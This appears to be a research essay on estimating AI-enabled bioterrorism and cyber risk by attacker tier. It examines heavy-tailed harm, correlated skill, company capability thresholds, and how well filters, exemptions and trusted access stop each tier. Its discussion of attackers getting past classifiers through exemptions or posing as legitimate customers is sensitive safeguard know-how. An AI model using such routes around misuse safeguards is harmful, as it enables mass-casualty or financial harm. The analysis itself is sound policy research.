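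However, two attackers with different resources who release the same contagious virus should cause about the same number of deaths, because after release, its spread depends on the virus and the public response. Clauset and Gleditsch also found that more experienced terrorist groups did not carry out deadlier attacks, although most of those attacks used guns and bombs.

Righetti defends the assumption of equal harm across attackers mainly on practical grounds. He keeps the model simple so that readers can follow it, and they can try their own assumptions in an online version. He takes his death tolls from natural pandemics, which can't show whether a biologist's epidemic would be worse than a novice's.

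### Why rare attackers can dominate an average

Harm is heavy-tailed when rare, extreme outcomes contribute much of the average. Suppose weak attackers succeed 100 times a year and kill 10 people each time, or 1,000 people a year. Strong attackers succeed once a century. Of every 100 strong successes, 99 kill 1,000 people and one kills 10 million, so the average is about 101,000 deaths per success, or about 1,010 a year.

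The two tiers carry almost the same risk. But in a typical century, weak attackers would cause 100,000 deaths and strong ones 1,000, so an estimate based on that record would attribute 1% of the harm to the strong tier instead of half.

Righetti's own range for deaths per epidemic, 0.1 to 10 million, has a fairly heavy tail. If it describes a lognormal distribution, then

average = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(top of the 90% range / bottom of the range) / 3.29

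This gives σ = 1.4, a median of 1 million deaths and an average of 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million in the model. The one in twenty epidemics that kill more than 10 million people account for about 40% of expected deaths.

Now suppose that a PhD's epidemics have the same median but a wider range, from about 36,000 to 27 million deaths. Their average is 7.6 million, which is 2.8 times as high, so PhDs would tie with STEM bachelors after uplift even though the typical PhD's epidemic was no deadlier. As far as Righetti knows, nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic of this kind, so there are no data for estimating such a difference.

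In cyber, the ranking of attackers by harm can depend on whether one counts total losses or catastrophes. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cyber harm. About 73% of this comes from the two weakest of their five attacker tiers, through phishing, email fraud and common malware. Most of that share consists of small losses, far below the $1 billion in damage from a single incident that California law treats as catastrophic, so strong attackers may still cause more of the catastrophes. The 73% is only illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline for each kind of attack so that the total came to $500 billion.

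### States and the worst biological catastrophes

A forum post attributes most biological risk to poorly resourced people and groups, even for catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity. It attributes 65–95% of the risk of such catastrophes to non-state attackers, 5–25% to state programmes, and about 5% to accidents by well-intentioned scientists. These estimates differ from what one might expect if the worst outcomes matter most, which is that states would account for most of the risk because they have the most resources.

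The author's reasons mostly concern intent. State programmes have usually preferred weapons that don't spread, and a contagious one could infect the state's own population. This does not always deter states from developing such weapons, as the Soviet Union's work on genetically engineered smallpox shows. But the author considers a state's intentional use of a contagious weapon about as likely as intentional use of nuclear weapons. More than 80% of the state risk in this estimate comes from accidental or unauthorised releases. Leaving those out would reduce the states' share from 5–25% to at most 1–5% of the original total. Non-state attackers, by contrast, include many people who would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means.

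These figures come from general judgement, and their author warns against taking them literally. If the split is 65% non-state to 25% state, the risk from states would have to be 2.6 times as high to equal the non-state risk. If the split is 95% to 5%, it would have to be 19 times as high. The estimate also does not show whether PhDs or novices matter more, because "non-state" includes both lone amateurs and wealthy cults with their own scientists.

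### Skill shared between steps

People who pass one hard step are more likely to pass the next, because the same skill helps with both. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack with three steps. A hundred of them are skilled and pass each step 80% of the time, and the other 900 pass each step 10% of the time. Applying the average pass rate of 17% to all three steps gives a 0.5% chance of success, or about 5 successes. The true number is 52, and 51 of them come from the skilled group.

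For two steps, the error has a simple form. If s is a person's chance of passing each step, then

average of s² = (average of s)² + variance of s

Multiplying averages ignores the variance, so it understates success whenever people differ in skill. The relative error grows with each additional step.

A modeller can avoid the error by estimating each step only for the people who passed the earlier ones:

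| Step | People who reach it | Share who are skilled | People who pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 170 | 17% |
| 2 | 170 | 47% | 73 | 43% |
| 3 | 73 | 88% | 52 | 71% |

Multiplying these three rates gives the correct 5.2%. The steps are no easier than before, but most of the unskilled people have dropped out.

Splitting attackers into tiers corrects less of the error, because each tier still mixes skilled and unskilled people. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are graduates, and 80 of the 100 skilled people are among them. Multiplying averages within each tier predicts 11 successes by graduates and 1.3 by the others, but the true figures are 41 and 11. The prediction is too low by a factor of almost 4 for graduates and more than 8 for the others, who include too few skilled people to raise their average much.

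This can change which tier produces the most successes. If the lower tier were five times as large, with the same proportion of skilled people, it would produce 55 successes to the graduates' 41. Multiplying averages would put the graduates ahead, with 11 successes to the lower tier's 6.5.

#### How modellers handle it

Righetti makes both corrections. He divides attackers by education and raises novices' operational success rate to reflect that they have already succeeded in the laboratory. Several reviewers of an earlier draft had pointed out that success at the two stages was probably correlated, but he chose not to add a formal correlation term, again to keep the model simple. He also notes that no adjustment is needed if laboratory success is mostly luck.

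Whether this is enough depends on how much attackers within each tier vary. Some experts told Righetti that certain novices learn laboratory skills very quickly while others might need years. If so, we can't infer much about the people most likely to succeed from an estimate for the typical person with a STEM bachelor's degree.

In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues use the same success rates for a step whatever the attacker's tier, and neglect correlation between steps. In their biological model, they define each rate for one tier and only for attackers who have passed every earlier step. Multiplying these rates gives, in principle, the exact probability of passing every step, but only if experts estimate each rate for the attackers who got that far. An expert asked about a novice who has already passed three hard steps may still picture an ordinary novice. Anterola and colleagues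 accept that experts disagree about whether such estimates capture the correlation between steps.

Their biological model also allows for more than one way to pass a step. If an attacker has two independent routes, each with a 17% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.83² = 31%, so a model with only one route understates the risk. Correlated skill makes an attacker more likely to complete a long chain of steps than if the chances were independent, but it makes a second route less useful. In the mixed group of 1,000, someone who fails by one route is probably unskilled and likely to fail by the other, so the chance that at least one works is 27%.

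### The 2008 critique

Attackers with several routes can also choose between them. That choice was the main issue in a dispute over the US Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism risk assessment, from 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents using an event tree, a branching diagram that runs from an attacker's decision to the consequences. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including those for the attacker's choice of target and agent.

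A National Academies committee reviewed the work at the department's request. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2008), lists mathematical and statistical mistakes, models more detailed than the data could support, and doubts about how the assessment represented terrorists. Five committee members set out that last objection in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that the department treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures, even though terrorists look for weaknesses and choose the attack that best serves their goals.

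Their example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the same method beforehand would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

A small figure for one scenario can be correct, since the total adds up all the scenarios. But the estimate is wrong if it spreads probability over attacks that a capable attacker would never choose. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, of which one kills 3,000 people and the rest kill 30 each. If all are equally likely, the average is about 60 deaths, but an attacker who can find and carry out the worst one kills 3,000.

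Which tier causes more deaths can depend on how strong attackers choose their attacks. Suppose weak attackers succeed 100 times a year but can carry out only the attacks that kill 30 people, while strong attackers succeed 10 times a year and can carry out any attack. The weak tier accounts for 83% of deaths if strong attackers choose at random, but only 9% if they choose the deadliest attack.

The Department of Homeland Security replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments.

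### What attackers know that defenders don't

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise a formula very close to the risk equation: the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. Brown had served on the committee. One of their examples shows how pooling strong and weak attackers can mislead a defender:

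| Invented record of successes | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with type B. In the last row, type A attacks are four times as likely to succeed, but only because elite attackers carry out most of them. A defender who saw only that row would defend against type A. If the new defences pushed everyone towards type B, successes would rise from 615 to about 1,030.

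The example doesn't explain why elite attackers hardly ever use a method that works 91% of the time. Type B may need a rare opportunity, in which case many elite attackers could not switch to it. The example still shows why a modeller needs success rates for each combination of tier and method. SaferAI's nine scenarios mostly pair each tier with its own method and target, so they can't be used to predict which methods attackers would switch to if one became harder.

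#### Research before an attack

Attackers can also investigate their options before choosing. Brown and Cox imagine a terrorist with two plans: A has a 30% chance of success and B has a 60% chance. Without defences, either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the death toll of one plan to 100,000 or of both to 200,000. The middle row below follows their worked case, and the other two apply the same assumptions:

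| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender protects against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting only against B is best if the attacker learns nothing, because B is then the attacker's obvious choice. If the attacker can test B and fall back on A, protecting against both saves 576,000 lives instead of 540,000.

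Research also raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 60% to 72%, although neither plan has become easier. An AI system that helped attackers compare plans could have this effect, and experts who estimated each plan separately would miss it. Brown and Cox suggest that well-informed attackers may pose less of a threat because they abandon plans that would fail. In this example, well-informed attackers attack less often but succeed just as often as an attacker who can test only B.

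Patience has a similar effect. Suppose a target is usually well defended, so an attack has a 10% chance of success, but on one day in ten the chance rises to 60%. Someone who attacks on a random day succeeds 15% of the time, while someone who can recognise and wait for a good day succeeds 60% of the time. Using the average for everyone would understate the patient attacker's success rate fourfold. Well-resourced attackers can presumably wait longer, so the error would mostly affect estimates for the strong tiers.

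#### The reply and the rejoinder

Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. He also objected that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't allow for information they don't have, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

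The examples prove that the formula can rank risks wrongly when its factors are correlated, but they don't show how often this happens or how large the errors are. Brown and Cox also cite research in which experts predicted political events and conflicts slightly worse than chance. That is a good reason to distrust estimates of what attackers will choose, though it applies less clearly to technical estimates, such as the chance of completing a laboratory step.

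### Alternatives to fixed probabilities

Parnell and colleagues recommend models that use attackers' goals to calculate what they would do, instead of asking experts for the probability of each choice. One option is a decision model that treats the actions of terrorists and the US government as choices, and treats events such as acquiring an agent, or the consequences of an attack, as uncertain. In another, the defender invests, the attacker sees this and responds, and the defender reacts to the attack. The third is a game-theoretic model in which each side chooses its best action given what the other might do, and the consequences vary randomly.

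These models replace uncertain probabilities with assumptions about what attackers want and know. This seems to work better for strong attackers than for weak ones. A state agency probably compares its options carefully, but lone terrorists are often incompetent and prone to mistakes, according to the research Righetti cites, and many terrorists aren't very strategic. A modeller who assumed that every amateur found the best available attack would greatly overestimate the risk from the weak tier.

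Brown and Cox prefer robust decisions, which don't need a single probability for each attack. The defender lists every set of probabilities consistent with what is known and picks the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the two-plan example, the defender protects against both plans, which lowers the worst case from 342,000 expected deaths to 144,000 but results in 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful.

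Righetti takes a semi-quantitative approach, combining numerical estimates with a written account of what they leave out. He cites a 2009 article by Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn that recommends this approach for terrorism because attacks are rare. Next to his intent rates, for example, he explains that terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and media coverage may inspire imitators. He also suggests that few people would persist with a biological weapon because easier methods exist. If AI made biology easier, some of those people might switch to it. Readers can learn about this risk from the written account, but the model's total changes only if someone also raises the intent rate.

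Defenders adapt as well. Anterola and colleagues leave AI's benefits to defenders out of their main estimate, then test what happens if defensive AI prevents 25%, 50% or 75% of the harm that AI adds through the two weakest tiers. At 75%, the total falls from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion a year, and the three stronger tiers' share rises from 27% to 59%. The stronger tiers overtake the weakest two once defenders prevent about 63% of the weak tiers' added harm. The test still assumes that attackers keep the same methods, but criminals who could no longer make money from phishing might turn to something else.

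## When does the choice of attacker change a decision?

Assumptions about attackers change a decision when they move an estimate across a limit or change which safeguard prevents the most harm. Both happen in Righetti's bioterrorism model. With all three of his tiers of attacker included, AI adds about $105 billion of harm a year in his main scenario, just over the $100 billion he uses as a limit. Without the top tier, PhD biologists, the figure is about $92 billion. Stopping AI from helping the two lower tiers would prevent about seven times as much harm as stopping it from helping PhD biologists. If the limit were $1 billion, any one of the three tiers would exceed it, so the choice of attacker wouldn't affect whether the estimate crossed the limit.

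### The $100 billion limit

The limit comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. Under its definition, harm is severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti reads the dollar part as $100 billion and values each life at $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The same conversion works for his reviewers' estimates:

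| Whose medians | Expected deaths a year, without and with AI | Extra deaths | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 to 14,000 | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| All 11 reviewers | 2,000 to 8,000 | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| The six subject experts | 5,000 to 7,000 | 2,000 | $18 billion |

Only Righetti's estimate reaches $100 billion, and it would fall below that if the value of life were 5% lower. The subtraction is approximate, because the difference between two medians may not equal the median difference. If Righetti's simulated totals are roughly lognormal, using averages instead of medians would raise his estimated increase to about 50,000 deaths a year, or about $450 billion. The choice between a median and an average therefore matters about as much here as the choice between Righetti's estimate and those of his reviewers.

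The definition's threshold for deaths is much easier to meet than its $100 billion threshold. At $8.75 million per life, $100 billion corresponds to about 11,400 deaths, whereas "thousands" could mean 2,000. Righetti's estimate and the pooled reviewers' estimate are both clearly in the thousands, and the subject experts' estimate is borderline.

A yearly average may also be the wrong figure to compare with this definition, which seems to describe the damage from an event. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people, so every one would count as severe harm. Whether OpenAI should act would then depend on how likely an epidemic is, and the definition sets no threshold for that likelihood.

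In the virus discovery scenario, the disagreement between Righetti and the subject experts no longer matters. His median estimates imply 50,000 extra deaths a year, valued at about $440 billion, and theirs imply 63,000, valued at about $550 billion.

### Which tiers push the estimate over

The central values in Righetti's model also show how much of the $105 billion comes from each tier:

| Attackers counted | Harm added by AI each year | Over $100 billion? | Over $1 billion? |
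|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs only | $13 billion | No | Yes |
| STEM bachelors only | $71 billion | No | Yes |
| STEM bachelors and others | $92 billion | No | Yes |
| All three tiers | $105 billion | Yes | Yes |

The $1 billion figure is California's limit for damage from a single incident, which Anterola and colleagues use as a rough reference point for yearly harm.

Assumptions about intent affect the estimate more than whether PhDs are included. If AI made attackers more capable but no more likely to try, all three tiers together would add only about $57 billion. So a developer checking whether AI crosses the $100 billion limit would learn more from better evidence on intent than from a more precise estimate of what PhDs can do.

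### Attackers named in company thresholds

AI companies mostly set limits as capability thresholds rather than dollar amounts. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model could do or help someone do. The biological thresholds of three leading companies all specify an attacker, but most of their cyber thresholds don't.

The table uses the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. For Google DeepMind, it uses the September 2025 wording as Anterola and colleagues quote it. The last column is an interpretation. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

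| Threshold | Attacker named | Tier whose risk it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees | STEM bachelors |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Groups too large or rich for Righetti's model |
| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | STEM bachelors |
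| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 3 | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work without people | PhDs and above, for novel threats |
| OpenAI, cyber Tier 2 | Small organisations | Roughly OC2 and OC3 |
| OpenAI, cyber Tier 3 | None | No particular tier |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | "Low to medium resourced actors" | All of Righetti's tiers, and perhaps small groups |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None | Whichever tiers add severe harm |

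Anthropic's upper threshold applies to a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes but would still need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist.

The attacker named in Anthropic's thresholds has changed over time. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026, as Anterola and colleagues report, the example was a moderately resourced team backed by experts, and three months later it was a well-resourced team without a specialist. The same model could therefore cross one version of the threshold but not another.

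Other companies have also been changing their wording. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's thresholds, and an April 2026 update to the post adds "tracked capability levels" for less extreme risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework*.

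#### Experts using known agents

These thresholds leave a gap for skilled people who want to make a known virus. OpenAI's Tier 2 covers novices, and Anthropic's lower threshold similarly refers to people with basic backgrounds. OpenAI's Tier 3 covers experts only if the threat is new, while Tier 1, the lowest, explicitly includes minor help to experts.

If AI doubled PhDs' laboratory success and helped nobody else, total risk in Righetti's model would rise by 74%, because PhDs account for about three quarters of the baseline. This would mean about 1,500 extra deaths a year, or $13 billion, from an AI system that might not reach any of the thresholds for novices or for novel agents.

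Anthropic's safeguards partly close the gap. Once a model crosses the lower threshold, the company recommends that developers make a strong argument that no individual user or relatively small team, including people with PhDs, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But this recommendation applies only after the model has been found to help people with less training.

#### Cyber thresholds without an attacker

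According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cyber. It reached that level because, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The attacker's skill matters less when a model needs so little guidance, so it makes some sense to leave the attacker out of the assessment, although the attacker's money and access to the model still matter.

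For cyber misuse, Amazon describes the attacker as a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, and Microsoft describes someone of low to medium skill. Anthropic dropped its undecided cyber category in February 2026.

### Building the attacker into a threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose setting a common minimum threshold for biology by estimating the chance of success separately for each kind of attacker. They define four kinds, from novices with basic STEM training to state programmes, and match the novices to all three companies' lower thresholds. Experts would estimate a novice's chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones.

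The threshold would apply when the 90th percentile of simulated uplift exceeded a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling of success. Most of the improvement would also have to come from obtaining materials, preparing the agent or delivering it. Without this condition, a model that only improved planning could trigger the threshold while hardly changing the chance of a successful attack. Nobody has collected the estimates this would need, so the proposal can't yet be applied to a model.

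A model would cross their cyber threshold by completing "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated network attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The threshold doesn't specify an attacker, and the token budget is the only part of it that reflects an attacker's resources.

The number of trials also matters. Anterola and colleagues want to avoid a verdict based on one lucky run, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the standard method they choose, a single success meets this condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would meet it in 40% of ten-run tests.

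In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest using Bayesian networks to combine different kinds of evidence. Using phishing as an example, they turn findings about how AI changes it into measurable variables, such as the realism, targeting and volume of messages. They draw the probabilities from benchmarks, expert testing and other evaluations, and the network combines them into a risk estimate that can change as evidence arrives. They don't propose a single definitive threshold, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

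A network of this kind can include the attacker's skill as a variable. Suppose that 3% of novices' AI-assisted phishing campaigns succeed, that 8% of experts' do, and that the limit on the average success rate is 4%. If novices run 90% of campaigns, the average is 3.5%, which is under the limit. If they run 75%, the average is about 4.3%, which is over it. A developer who assumed that every attacker was a novice would estimate 3% in both cases and miss that the second exceeds the limit.

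### Which safeguards stop which attackers

A safeguard's value depends on how much it hinders each tier and how much harm that tier does. If it cuts tier i's risk by a fraction fᵢ, then

reduction in total risk = sum over tiers of (risk share of tier i × fᵢ)

Suppose background checks in laboratories halve PhDs' chance of success, and stricter checks on people who order DNA halve everyone else's. With Righetti's central values, the better measure depends on whether AI has already helped the lower tiers:

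| Measure | Reduction in risk at baseline | Reduction in "AI Lab and Ops Coach" |
|---|---|---|
| Halves PhDs' success | 37% | 11% |
| Halves the two lower tiers' success | 13% | 39% |

At baseline, the measure against the lower tiers would have to be nearly three times as effective as the one against PhDs to prevent as much harm. After uplift, the measure against PhDs would have to be almost four times as effective as the other. Costs matter too, but a shift this large could easily change which measure a government should fund first.

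Safeguards on the AI system itself can remove only the harm that AI adds. Each tier's share of that added harm therefore matters when evaluating these safeguards, and PhDs account for just 12% of it.

#### Filters and exemptions

Anthropic's safeguards for its lower threshold include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, though trusted users can get exemptions. These safeguards should work better against novices than experts, because a PhD biologist is more likely to have a legitimate reason for an exemption.

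In the worst case, the filters completely stop AI from helping either lower tier, but every PhD who wants to attack gets an exemption. AI would then add $13 billion of harm a year instead of $105 billion, and PhDs would account for about 85% of the remaining risk. The next safeguard should therefore probably target them, for example by monitoring exempt users more closely.

The choice of attacker also affects how well a company must protect the model from theft. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft at its lower threshold, and security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, which RAND designed to resist most OC4 operations, at its upper threshold. Planning for a better-resourced attacker would likely cost far more.

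#### Limiting who can use the model

Anterola and colleagues estimate how well different forms of access keep out each of their five cyber tiers, which run from low-skill attackers (AT1) to state-level ones (AT5). Under "trusted access", the developer checks who its users are. Few low-skill attackers would pass the checks, whereas a state could pose as a legitimate customer. Multiplying their rates by the harm each tier would add with public access gives:

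| Tier | Harm added with public access | Fraction left under trusted access | Harm added with trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | $26.4 billion | 0.1% | $26 million |
| AT2 | $23.3 billion | 0.5% | $116 million |
| AT3 | $18.0 billion | 0.9% | $162 million |
| AT4 | $0.24 billion | 4.5% | $11 million |
| AT5 | $0.01 billion | 9% | $1 million |
| Total | $67.9 billion | 0.5% | $316 million |

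Public access would add far more than the $1 billion reference point, and trusted access would add less. This result depends on giving each tier of attacker its own rate of getting past the checks. If every attacker got past them as easily as a state, trusted access would add about $6.1 billion, which is also over the reference point.

Trusted access also changes which tier matters most. AT3, which covers ransomware and data theft against large companies, accounts for 27% of the added harm with public access and 51% with trusted access.

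AT5 hardly matters in this table because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds almost nothing to what states can do. If AI instead added $7.6 billion a year in that tier, about a quarter of its assumed baseline, the figure for trusted access would exceed $1 billion. The assumption about states could therefore determine whether trusted access is justified, even though it barely affects the case against public access.

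Filters without identity checks prevent much less in these estimates, leaving $39.3 billion a year in added harm. They remove 40% of the added harm from AT1 and 55% from AT5, perhaps because a request for a phishing email looks more innocent than a request for an advanced exploit. Releasing a model's weights doubles the added harm from every tier, bringing the total to $135.8 billion, since anyone can then remove the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues chose all these rates and describe them as targets for auditors to check, so the comparison between tiers is more useful than the dollar figures.

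### One named attacker or all of them?

A threshold that names one type of attacker is much easier to test than one that adds up risk across tiers. A developer can recruit people with STEM degrees, give half of them the model and count how many in each group finish a laboratory task. Nobody can run a similar trial on states or terrorist groups. Adding up the tiers also requires estimates of how many people in each would attack, which are among the weakest numbers in Righetti's model.

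Novices also have the most room to improve, which is a good reason to test them first but a weaker reason to test only them. One assessment that Righetti cites gives "somewhat capable groups" a 40–50% chance of success without AI, and a group with a 40% chance could still more than double its chances.

The main argument for adding up the tiers is that a death is equally bad whoever causes it. A limit on total harm has to include the harm from every tier, because each tier can be under the limit while the total is over it. In Righetti's main scenario, no single tier reaches $100 billion.

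A developer can combine the two approaches by working backwards from the total harm to a pass mark for a test on one type of attacker. With Righetti's scenario values for everything except STEM bachelors' laboratory success, the added harm across all three tiers reaches $100 billion when about 10% of STEM bachelors can make the virus. If only STEM bachelors count, the figure is about 15%. The developer still runs a trial on novices, but the pass mark allows for the harm that other attackers would do.

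The difference between those pass marks would be hard to detect. In a trial with 77 people using AI, as in the study by Hong and colleagues, the expected number of successes would be about 8 at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The calculation also assumes that PhDs' success doubles whatever the effect on novices. If AI helped experts more than that, which a trial on novices alone would not reveal, the pass mark for novices would have to be lower. Separate tests on experts would help, but Anterola and colleagues note that many current biological evaluations concentrate on novices.
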